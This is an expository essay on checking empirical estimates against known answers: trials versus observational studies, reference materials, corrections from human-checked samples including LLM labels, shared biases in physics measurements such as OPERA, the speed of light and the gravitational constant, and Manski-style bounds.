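A randomised trial gives a known answer, apart from its own random error, for the effect that an observational study tries to estimate. The economist Robert LaLonde first made the comparison between the two influential. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used an American programme of the 1970s that gave work experience to disadvantaged people and chose its participants at random. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and applied the usual methods of the time.

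The table shows results for women on welfare, in 1982 dollars, with standard errors in brackets. The first column of figures is a negative control, because the programme could not have affected earnings in 1975, before it began.

| Comparison group | "Effect" on 1975 earnings | Effect on 1979 earnings, regression | Effect on earnings growth, 1975–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls (585 women) | −22 (122) | 861 (306) | 833 (323) |
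| Women in a national survey file (11,132) | −5,813 (309) | −2,650 (365) | 3,578 (280) |
| Household heads on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976 (118) | −100 (208) | 2,915 (543) | 3,145 (557) |

With the large survey group, one standard method made the programme look very harmful and another made it look four times as good as it was. Both standard errors were small enough to make the results seem conclusive. The estimated effect on 1975 earnings shows that something was badly wrong with this group.

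The small survey group is more troubling because it passes that check and still gives more than three times the right answer. These women earned about as much as the trainees in 1975. But the programme had recruited women at a low point, and the randomised controls' earnings rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979 without the training, while the small survey group's reached only $1,602. The trainees would therefore have out-earned the survey group even without the programme.

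In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba compared the male trainees only with similar men from the surveys and came close to the trial's figure. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reviewed four decades of this work and reanalysed the data. They found that modern methods give similar estimates once the analyst keeps only comparable people. But tests on 1975 earnings generally still show a difference between trainees and survey men that the recorded variables do not explain. The methods agree because they use the same recorded variables in much the same way, so their agreement cannot show whether unrecorded variables bias the estimates.

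The benchmark also depends on who is in the sample. The trial's effect was $886 for all the men LaLonde studied, but $1,794 for the trainees and controls whom Dehejia and Wahba could use because they had earlier earnings records. This smaller sample included 62% of the trainees.

Hormone therapy is the best-known medical case. In 2000 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed American nurses for decades, reported that women taking hormones after menopause had a 39% lower risk of major coronary disease (interval 29% to 48%) than women who never had. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, found a 29% higher risk with oestrogen and progestin (interval 2% to 63%).

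Women who take hormones differ in health and wealth from women who do not, but the comparison was also flawed. The trial found the greatest harm soon after women started treatment, and most current users have already come through that period. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) used the nurses' data to compare women who were just starting hormones with similar women who were not. Risk was 42% higher for those starting in the first two years, with an interval from 8% lower to 120% higher. Over the whole follow-up, the two groups had about the same risk. The researchers attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to the length of follow-up and to how recently the women had reached menopause. The new analysis is persuasive, but the researchers already knew the trial's result, which makes a match easier to find.

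Two larger projects do not rely on a single famous case. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. For each experiment, they discarded the randomised control group and tried to recover the effect by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who happened not to, using more than 5,000 recorded facts about each user. The table gives the median percentage increase that each method attributed to the advertisements.

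| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The platform shows advertisements to people who are likely to respond, so people who see an advertisement were already more likely to respond than people who do not. Adjusting for thousands of variables with flexible models did not correct for this selection.

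The Harvard-led RCT-DUPLICATE project had better results with drugs. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had used insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.82, and in 66% of cases the claims estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval. Perfect agreement is the wrong standard because both studies have random error. Even if two studies are unbiased and equally precise, one's estimate falls inside the other's interval only about 83% of the time.

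For the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93 and the share was 88%. For the other 16, they were 0.53 and 50%. The team made this split after seeing the results, so the contrast may be exaggerated. It still suggests many failures came from studying somewhat different patients or treatments, not only from hidden confounding.

These results do not give a general error rate for observational research. Insurance claims work fairly well for estimating the effects of drugs when researchers can use them to imitate the drugs' trials, but Facebook's records work badly for estimating the effects of advertisements. A researcher with a question that no trial has answered must still judge which known case it resembles. Researchers also tend to use observational data when a trial would be impractical or unethical, and those questions may be harder to answer than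 the ones that trials have settled.

### Reference materials in the laboratory

The simplest way to find the fault in a shrunken ruler is to measure an object of known length, and laboratories test their instruments the same way. A standards institute measures a material by the most reliable method available and certifies the value and its uncertainty. A laboratory then measures the material as if it were an ordinary sample.

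Suppose a serum has a certified cholesterol level of 5.00 units, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. A laboratory takes 25 readings, which average 5.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimated bias is 0.15, and its standard uncertainty is √(0.02² + 0.10²/25) = 0.028. Thousands of readings would shrink the second term almost to zero, but the uncertainty of the bias could not fall below 0.02, the uncertainty of the certified value.

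One reference material is not enough to correct every sample. An instrument that adds 0.15 to every reading and one that reads 3% too high give the same result at 5.00, but at 8.00 their errors are 0.15 and 0.24. Measuring a second material near 8.00 shows which error the instrument has.

The material must also behave like the samples the laboratory measures, a property metrologists call commutability. Manufacturers often freeze-dry serum or add preservatives to make it last, and this changes the readings of some instruments. If the preservative accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 in this example, the true bias for fresh blood is only 0.05. Subtracting 0.15 would then make every patient's result 0.10 too low, twice the original error. Laboratories guard against this by measuring fresh patient samples alongside the reference material, using both the routine method and a more accurate one.

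### Check a random part of the data

A control or reference material always differs somewhat from the case of interest. A researcher can avoid that problem by finding the right answer for a random sample of the actual items.

Suppose someone wants to know what share of 100,000 documents are complaints. A computer program labels all of them and puts the share at 40%. The usual interval is ±0.3 points, which reflects only the random error of 100,000 labels. Experts then read 500 documents chosen at random and find that the program wrongly labeled 40 as complaints and missed 10 complaints. In this sample, the program overstates the share by (40 − 10)/500 = 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 6 = 34%.

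The uncertainty comes mostly from the correction. For each checked document, let d be the program's label minus the expert's label, so that d is 1, 0 or −1. Its mean is 0.06 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error of the corrected share is

√(0.0964/500 + 0.24/100,000) = 0.0140,

which gives an interval of ±2.7 points. Here 0.24 is the variance of the program's labels.

| Estimate | Share of complaints | 95% interval |
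|---|---|---|
| 100,000 program labels, uncorrected | 40% | ±0.3 points |
| 500 expert labels alone | 34% | ±4.2 points |
| Program labels corrected with the 500 | 34% | ±2.7 points |

Without the program's labels, the experts would have to read about 1,150 documents to reach ±2.7 points, so the labels save about 650 readings. Having the program label a million more documents would hardly narrow the interval, because the term that depends on the 500 expert readings would not change.

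Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave this approach its current name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it from averages to regression coefficients and other quantities. Survey statisticians already knew the idea as double sampling, and Aaron Tenenbein worked out a version for misclassified yes-or-no data in 1970.

The correction does not require the program's labels to be accurate, but inaccurate labels make it imprecise. If the program were wrong on 30% of documents, with the same net error of 6 points, the interval would be ±4.8 points, wider than the interval from the 500 expert labels alone. A later refinement multiplies the program's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the checked documents. If the program's labels are useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the expert labels. In the original example the best weight is about 0.76,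 which narrows the interval slightly, to ±2.5 points.

The checked documents must be a random sample of the ones in question, and the experts must label them correctly. If the experts choose short, clear documents, on which the program overstates by only 2 points, the corrected figure will be 38%. If they see the program's label before deciding, they may repeat its mistakes, and the correction will not remove the errors they share.

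Researchers now often use large language models as a cheap source of labels. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, had a language model label texts for politeness, political stance and bias, and report its confidence in each label. They were more likely to ask people to label a text when the model was less confident, and they corrected for the unequal chances of selection. This kept the confidence intervals valid and reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each of the three settings.

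Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. Even with the best models, about one conclusion in three was wrong. Corrections based on human labels reduced false findings, but only by missing many more real ones.

Many hypotheses concern a difference between groups, and a program's errors can differ between groups too. Suppose a program estimates the share of complaints in two groups of 50,000 documents each. The true share is 34% in both, but the program overstates it by 10 points in one group and 2 points in the other. The estimates will be 44% and 36%, a false gap of 8 points with a margin of error of only ±0.6 points. Subtracting the average bias of 6 points from both estimates doesn't change the gap. Correcting each group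 separately, using 250 checked documents from each, removes the false gap on average, but it widens the margin to about ±5 points, so a real gap of 3 points would usually go undetected.

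## Measure the same thing by an independent route

Controls and reference materials work when someone knows the right answer to a closely similar question. When nobody does, a researcher can measure the unknown quantity by a different method and compare the results. Agreement is evidence for both results, but it is weaker evidence if one fault could have affected both measurements.

### What a hundred agreeing results are worth

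Suppose k studies estimate the same quantity. Each result is the true value, plus a bias b that all the studies share, plus a random error of its own with standard deviation σ. Nobody knows b, so treat it as a draw from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which stands for how large such biases tend to be. Averaging the results cuts the variance of the random errors to σ²/k but leaves b as it was, so

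variance of the average = τ² + σ²/k.

The table takes σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a bias too small to notice in any single study.

| Results averaged | Error if there were no bias, σ/√k | Actual error, one shared bias | Actual error, a separate bias in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

If results share a bias of 0.5, averaging more of them cannot bring the error below 0.5. The average of a hundred such results is slightly less accurate than the average of five with separate biases. Separate biases are also easier to discover, because they increase the scatter of the results from 1 to √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, and with enough studies an analyst would notice the excess. A shared bias moves every result by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the scatter.

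It is therefore better to look for new methods before more results. If each method's bias has a variance of 0.25 and each result's random error has a variance of 1, a hundred results divided equally between two methods with independent biases have an error of √(0.25/2 + 1/100) = 0.37. Ten results, each by a different method, have a slightly smaller error of √(1.25/10) = 0.35.

The same arithmetic applies to meta-analysis, which pools the published studies of a question. Suppose 25 studies examine a drug that does nothing, each with a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithm of the relative risk. In every study, healthier patients were more likely to get the drug, which shifts the estimate by −0.2. The pooled estimate will be about −0.2 with a standard error of 0.02, so the drug will seem to cut the risk by 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 21%. The usual test of whether the studies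 disagree more than chance allows will not reveal the bias, because it is the same in every study.

Many analysts use a random-effects model, which gives each study its own deviation from the average and uses the scatter between studies to estimate the size of these deviations. If the bias also varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.1, this model would raise the standard error to 0.028. The larger standard error accounts for the part of the bias that varies, but the common part, −0.2, is still in the pooled estimate, and the interval still excludes zero by a wide margin. The flu vaccine studies that agreed with one another and were all wrong had a common bias of this kind.

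Analysts who work on the same dataset share its errors, so averaging their estimates doesn't remove those errors. Suppose 50 analysts estimate the effect of coffee on the lungs from the same 10,000 people, and nobody recorded who smoked. Their different ways of handling outliers might move each estimate by about 0.01, and averaging the 50 reduces this to 0.0014. Every estimate still has the same sampling error of 0.014 and the same bias of 0.30 from the missing variable. Comparing the estimates measures how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices, but it can't reveal a fault in how the data were produced.

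### Two clocks in Zanzibar

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a metrologists' parable about shared error. A tourist in Zanzibar asks a retired sea captain, who fires a gun at noon every day, how he knows when it is noon. The captain says he sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The tourist later asks the watchmaker how he knows his clocks are right, and the watchmaker says he sets them by the noonday gun.

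Suppose one man fires a gun each day by his watch, which he sets daily by another man's clock, and the other man sets that clock daily by the gun. The gun and the clock will agree every day. Even if both timepieces run perfectly, each man will make a small random error when he sets his, typically 10 seconds. The watch and the clock will differ by only about 10 seconds at any moment, but the errors will accumulate in the time they share. After a year and 730 settings, that time will typically be off by 10 × √730 ≈ 270 seconds, or four and a half minutes. Comparing the watch and the clock more often would not reveal this, but either man could find out by observing the sun.

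In real research, it is rarely so obvious that two sources depend on each other. One laboratory may have calibrated its instrument against another's, or two studies may use the same table of constants. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published 1986) cites Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron. His result was off by 0.6%, about three times its stated uncertainty, because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. The error was not discovered for 15 years. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity value would have tended to get the same wrong charge.

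### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had sent them 730 km through the ground to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and they had apparently arrived about 60 nanoseconds before light would have. The team used some 16,000 neutrinos and estimated the combined uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from the expected arrival time.

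Many physicists suspected the way the team had worked out the departure times. CERN produced the neutrinos in pulses that lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when a given neutrino had left. Instead, it had compared the shape of the pulses with the spread of the arrival times. CERN then sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so the team could time each neutrino individually. Twenty neutrinos timed this way arrived 62 nanoseconds early on average, with an uncertainty of about 4 nanoseconds.

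This repeat ruled out the departure times as the cause. But both measurements took their arrival times from the same clock. The clock received its time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface through about 8 km of optical fibre, and the connector at the end was not fully plugged in. The signal reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so the clock ran behind and every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

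The OPERA team found the loose connector when it checked the timing chain that winter. A comparison with LVD, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, showed how long the fault had lasted. Particles from cosmic rays occasionally cross both detectors, and the interval between the two records should stay the same from year to year. It had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and returned to its old value once the team fixed the connector, so the fault affected all of the neutrino data. A third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they had travelled at the speed of light. After correcting for the connector and for a smaller fault that had worked in the opposite direction, OPERA got the same result.

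The cross-check with LVD used only a few hundred particles collected over five years, none of them neutrinos from CERN. It was more informative than another 16,000 neutrinos would have been, because LVD did not use OPERA's clock.

### Results that agree because people expect them to

Laboratories can also share an error without sharing any equipment. Isaac illustrates this with the speed-of-light measurements in the table. The true value is 299,792.458 km per second.

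| Year | Investigators | Method | Speed of light (km per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Flickering light sent along two paths | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | Flickering light sent along two paths | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | Flickering light sent along two paths | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | Electromagnetic waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
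| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | Flickering light over several kilometres | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km per second for the speed of light. This was about 17 km per second too low, or four times the stated uncertainty. The four results from 1935 to 1941 were so close together that, if their errors had been independent and as large as stated, such close agreement would have occurred only about 1% of the time.

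In 1957 Birge wrote that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as they should have. He thought it unlikely that such different methods would all have systematic errors of the same size and direction. He proposed instead that a new precision experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects faults until the result comes close to that value, and then stops looking.

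A rough model shows how much bias this habit can produce. Suppose that each attempt gives a value scattered around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 km per second, and that the accepted value is 17 too low. Investigators publish any result within 10 of the accepted value. Otherwise they look for a fault, correct it and get a fresh value, which takes about four attempts on average. The published results will centre 13 below the truth and scatter by only 4.4, so they will agree more than twice as well as their stated uncertainty of 10 implies. If the next generation takes their average as the accepted value, its own results will still centre about 9 too low. The bias in this model comes entirely from stopping when a result is close to the accepted value, so it can arise even if every correction is a real improvement.

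Birge may have helped create the agreement himself. He had already suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary data of the 1935 experiment. He also set that experiment's uncertainty at ±6, after dividing its nearly 3,000 readings into a sharply peaked group of good ones and a widely scattered group of bad ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, and the true value is only about 1.4 of those standard deviations from the experiment's result.

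Radar helped to expose the error in Birge's value for the speed of light. During the Second World War, British bombers found their targets with Oboe, a radar system that calculated distances from the time a signal took to return. Its engineers found that Birge's value gave consistent errors, which mostly disappeared when they used a higher speed. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared distances from Shoran, an American radar system, with distances from ground surveys. He checked the equipment and calculations for other faults, then worked backwards from the surveyed distances to the speed and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently looked for the factor that would best reconcile the radar distances with the maps, and her answer implied 299,792.3 km/s. She also found that the discrepancy varied with distance, as it should if the speed was wrong. A fixed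 delay in the equipment would have put every distance out by the same amount.

These people had no reason to stop at the accepted value, because they were trying to match distances on the ground. Isaac concludes that precision deserves more credit than philosophers usually give it, since experimenters can judge it without relying on any physical theory. That seems only partly right. The 1935 measurement convinced Birge because it was precise, and it was wrong. Precision still matters, though, because a new method has to be precise enough to reveal the error. Anderson could hardly have detected an error of 17 with an uncertainty of 14, but Aslakson could with an uncertainty of 2.4.

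### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists now often prevent this kind of convergence with blind analysis. Someone outside the team adds a secret number to the data, or to a setting of the apparatus. The analysts make all their corrections and checks without knowing how far their result is from anyone else's, and remove the number only when they have finished. In the model above, investigators who couldn't see the distance to the accepted value would have published results centred on the truth, with a scatter of 10.

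Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, where a large team measured how the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves in a magnetic field. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that recorded the data. Six groups then analysed different parts of the data with different techniques, each with its own additional secret offset. After finalising their results, the groups removed their own offsets to compare the results. They learned the clock's offset only after deciding to publish.

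Isaac compares blinding with a way of treating faults in apparatus. In 2021 physicists measured the gravitational attraction between two gold spheres a millimetre wide. Larger objects moving outside the laboratory also pulled on the spheres, by an amount nobody could calculate. The team moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm and looked only for a force with that rhythm. The outside pulls did not follow it, so they became noise, which more data could average away. Averaging would not remove a disturbance caused by the moving sphere itself, because it would follow the same rhythm.

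Blinding has a similar limit, because it removes only the errors that come from knowing the answer. OPERA's team blinded its first analysis by using out-of-date timing corrections until the end, but the loose connector still affected the result. Blinding also cannot remove an assumption that every group of analysts shares, or a fault in the data they all use. If the result looks odd after unblinding and the team searches for faults, it is again in the position Birge described. A team can reduce this risk by writing down in advance which checks it will make and what would justify continuing.

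A careful measurement may also disagree with a faulty prediction. In 2021 Fermilab's value for the muon's magnetic moment differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, which many physicists took as a sign of undiscovered particles. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that a newer way of making the prediction agrees with experiment far better. The older calculations, which relied partly on the results of other experiments, still seem valid, and physicists do not know why the two methods disagree. Unless some unknown effect separates them, there is an error in the older experiments, in how theorists used them, or in the newer calculations. Blinding the muon measurement could not resolve this, because the conflict is between two predictions.

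### One balance in two laboratories

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses, and physicists know it much less precisely than most other constants. Clive Speake and Terry Quinn (2014) wrote in *The search for Newton's constant* that the spread of the measured values was nearly ten times what their uncertainties would suggest. Both belonged to a team that had measured G at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in Sèvres, France, and had obtained one of the highest values.

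The BIPM team measured the gravitational constant with a torsion balance, in which heavy cylinders attract smaller ones on a disk that hangs from a thin metal ribbon. It measured the attraction in two ways. In free mode, the disk turns until the twisted ribbon balances the pull, and the angle gives the force. In servo mode, a voltage holds the disk still, and the voltage gives the force. Physics Today's *Another close look at “big G”* (2013) reports that the two methods agreed in 2001, but on a value well above the best earlier one. Their combined value was 6.67559 ± 0.00027, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². According to *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*, the team then rebuilt and replaced most of the apparatus, and its next value was 6.67554 ± 0.00016.

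The team's two methods agreed, and so did its two experiments. But both methods used the same ribbon, masses and vacuum chamber, and the same people ran both experiments on the same principle. In 2016 BIPM sent the balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating the measurement. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* lists some of the changes his team made, such as a new disk and new control software. They also ran the experiment with both copper and sapphire heavy cylinders, in case the material mattered.

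Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one. According to NIST, he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses. Calculating G involves dividing by the masses, so the false weights shifted the answer by an amount that only Abbott knew. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the sealed envelope containing the number when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He decided to wait, without knowing whether the correction would move his result closer to the French one or further from it.

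He opened the envelope at a conference in July 2024. The number was large and negative, as he had hoped, but too large for the results to match. After two more years of analysis, no longer blind, the team published its result in *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports the new value as 6.67387 ± 0.00038. (NIST's online record of the paper, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, apparently from an earlier draft.) The value of 6.67387 is 0.025% below the French value, a gap of about four times the combined uncertainty, and much closer to the internationally recommended value of 6.67430.

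NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but the individual values in Kumar's *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) do not support that.

| Heavy cylinders | Servo mode | Free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 |
| Sapphire | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 |

In free mode the two materials agree within their uncertainties. In servo mode they differ by 0.0010, which is more than three combined standard errors and more than half of the gap between NIST and BIPM. Kumar calculates that the four values scatter nearly three times as much as their stated uncertainties allow. The team evidently took this into account, because it gave its final value a larger uncertainty than three of the four values have. All four are still well below the BIPM value.

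Using masses of two materials also helps identify the kind of error. The torque (twisting force) was about 31,200 piconewton metres with copper and 14,000 with sapphire. Free mode gave a higher torque than servo mode each time, by 1.4 to 2.0 piconewton metres in three copper runs and by 2.1 with sapphire. If one mode read a fixed percentage too high or too low, the difference should have been less than half as large with sapphire as with copper. A constant offset of about 1.9 fits all four figures much better. (Two reference serums distinguish an additive error from a proportional one in the same way.) Kumar bases this on only four numbers and assumes that their errors are independent. The data also cannot show whether free mode is too high or servo mode too low.

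NIST suggested that reproducing the French result might have resolved the mystery of the scattered values. That seems doubtful, because any fault built into the balance would have come with it to Maryland. Repeating an experiment with the same equipment is a weak way to confirm a result, but a good way to look for the cause of an error, because if the two results differ, the cause must be among the few things that changed.

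### How good stated uncertainties have been

The gravitational constant is an extreme case of a common problem. The chemist and statistician W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. He thought the stated errors had little to do with the real ones. Laboratories often estimated their errors from repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions. Those conditions keep a systematic error constant, so the scatter of the readings does not show it.

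Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements from particle physics of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. All six were made before 1973, and they agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found a cause in how the experiments worked.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) measured how common such disagreements are. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, paired the measurements of each quantity, and divided the difference in each pair by the combined uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal curve, the result would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

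| Field | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | Multiple that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

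Medical research does about as well as particle physics by this measure. But not every medical disagreement is an error, because a treatment may really work better in some groups of patients than in others.

The last row comes from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample, such as a piece of archaeological material for carbon dating, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These are the only comparisons in the table in which no laboratory could steer its result towards an accepted value, and they show the worst agreement. Some of the better agreement in the other rows may therefore come from laboratories steering towards the value they expected. But the laboratories also differ, since these exercises include commercial ones. In a subset of comparisons between national laboratories, 6.2% of pairs were more than 5 uncertainties apart, which is still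 more than in particle physics.

Even these figures probably understate the problem, because an error shared by all the measurements of a quantity cancels when you subtract one from another. The speed-of-light results of 1935 to 1941 would have looked excellent by Bailey's method.

Bailey also explains why experimenters' own checks miss such errors. They repeat a measurement at different times, with different instruments and under different conditions, but they can never change all the apparatus, methods, theory and people at once. Sometimes the cause is something nobody would think to vary. For the first five years of experiments at CERN's Large Electron Positron collider, nobody realised that local trains were affecting measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Better monitoring revealed odd variations in the magnetic field, which physicists traced to current leaking from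 an electric railway through the collider's vacuum pipe.

### What a disagreement shows

If two results differ by more than their uncertainties allow, there is an error somewhere. One of the measurements may be biased, its stated uncertainty may be too small, or the two may not measure the same thing. Isaac uses the parable to illustrate this. Suppose the watchmaker hears the noonday gun when his clocks show 12:08. He can reset the clocks to 12:00, split the difference and choose 12:04, or conclude that the captain now fires the gun when he is hungry rather than at noon. He cannot tell which is right from the eight-minute difference alone.

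Let two methods have biases b₁ and b₂ and negligible random error. Their results differ by b₁ − b₂, and infinitely many pairs of biases give the same difference. To estimate each bias, a researcher has to assume how large each is likely to be. Suppose the results differ by 10 units, and the researcher assumes that the biases follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 for the first method and 3 for the second. The best guess divides the difference in proportion to the squares of the standard deviations, 1 to 9, so the first method is off by 1 and the second by 9. If the researcher trusts both methods equally, the best guess from the same data is that each is off by 5.

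CODATA, the international committee that recommends a value for the gravitational constant, does not try to work out how much each experiment contributes to the disagreement among them. It multiplies the uncertainties of all 16 results it accepts by 3.9, which brings each result within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. The recommended value has an uncertainty of 22 parts per million. This method is reasonable if the 16 biases are separate, because they then partly cancel, but it does not protect against a bias that most of the experiments share. Kumar predicts that the next independent measurement will typically miss the average of the earlier ones by about three times its own stated uncertainty, if experimenters keep underestimating their errors as they have so far.

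A third method can settle a disagreement between two others only if it has its own sources of error, so the French results of 2001 and 2014 should count as little more than one result. Even independent results can mislead for a while. Someone who had measured the speed of light correctly in 1941 would have been alone in disagreeing with at least four published results.

The most convincing way to settle a disagreement is to find a fault that accounts for its size and direction. The loose connector explained OPERA's error, and the wrong viscosity explained Millikan's. Nobody has found such a fault for the gravitational constant. Ian Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory told Hunt, in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, that some tiny, obscure effect was a much more likely cause than unknown physics. Schlamminger's team did find one new effect,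 in which a small temperature difference in the vacuum chamber makes the remaining gas push on the balance. Schlamminger told The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that the French team had not allowed for this effect, but that it probably could not explain the whole difference. At NIST the gas produced a torque of about 1.4 piconewton metres, while the gap between the two laboratories corresponds to nearly 8. To explain the whole gap, the effect would have had to be more than five times as strong in Sèvres, and little is known about the temperatures and gas pressure inside the chamber there.

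## Put limits on the bias that remains

In the survey where 60% of people replied and 70% of the replies were yes, the researcher may have no control question, no second survey and no way to reach the other 40%. The size of the bias is then unknown but still limited. The researcher can work out which population figures are consistent with the data, or how different the people who didn't reply would have to be from those who did to overturn the result. The researcher can also give the bias a probability distribution and include that uncertainty in the estimate.

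### What each assumption buys

If none of the silent people would say yes, the population figure is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If all of them would, it is 42% + 40% = 82%. Manski calls this analysis agnostic because it assumes nothing about the missing people, and he shows that the range is always as wide as the share of missing answers. After allowing for random error, contacting more people narrows the range only slightly, from about 39% to 84% with 1,000 contacts to about 42% to 82% with a million.

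To get a narrower range from the same data, the researcher has to assume something about q, the share of nonrespondents who would say yes. The population share is 0.42 + 0.4q, so narrowing the range of q by 10 percentage points narrows the range of the population share by 4.

| Assumption about the silent | Range of q | Population figure | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 42% to 82% | 40 points |
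| No more likely to say yes than those who replied | 0% to 70% | 42% to 70% | 28 points |
| Within 20 points of those who replied | 50% to 90% | 62% to 78% | 16 points |
| Within 10 points of those who replied | 60% to 80% | 66% to 74% | 8 points |
| Exactly like those who replied | 70% | 70% | None |

If the population is evenly split, q is 20%, and the last three rows all exclude the true value. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility is the general form of this trade-off: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. A table like this one lets readers choose the row whose assumptions they find credible.

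Better data also narrow the range. Suppose interviewers pick 200 nonrespondents at random and keep trying until 160 have answered, half of them yes. The 40 who still have not answered represent only 8% of the population, so the agnostic range is 58% to 66%, widened by about 3 points at each end for the random error of the follow-up.

Agnostic ranges are much less useful when hardly anyone replies. At a 1% response rate, which Meng guessed for the 2016 election polls, the range is 99 points wide. If the researcher assumes that people who didn't reply are within 5 points of those who did, the range is the poll's figure plus or minus 4.95 points, so its width comes almost entirely from the assumption. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, when they reviewed Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. According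 to Manski, Cochran later thought the results too large to be useful.

### Bounds for slopes and treatments

The same approach works for measurement error. In the salt example, errors in the food diaries made the slope converge to 1 instead of 2. The econometrician Ragnar Frisch showed in 1934 that, with random error of this kind, the true slope lies between two limits. The lower limit is the regression slope, which would be right if the diaries were perfect. The upper limit is the variance of blood pressure divided by its covariance with recorded salt, which would be right if salt explained blood pressure completely. Here that is 261/18 = 14.5. This range is too wide to be much help, but a researcher who knows that at least 40% of the variance in the diaries reflects real differences in salt intake can cut the upper limit to 1/0.4 = 2.5.

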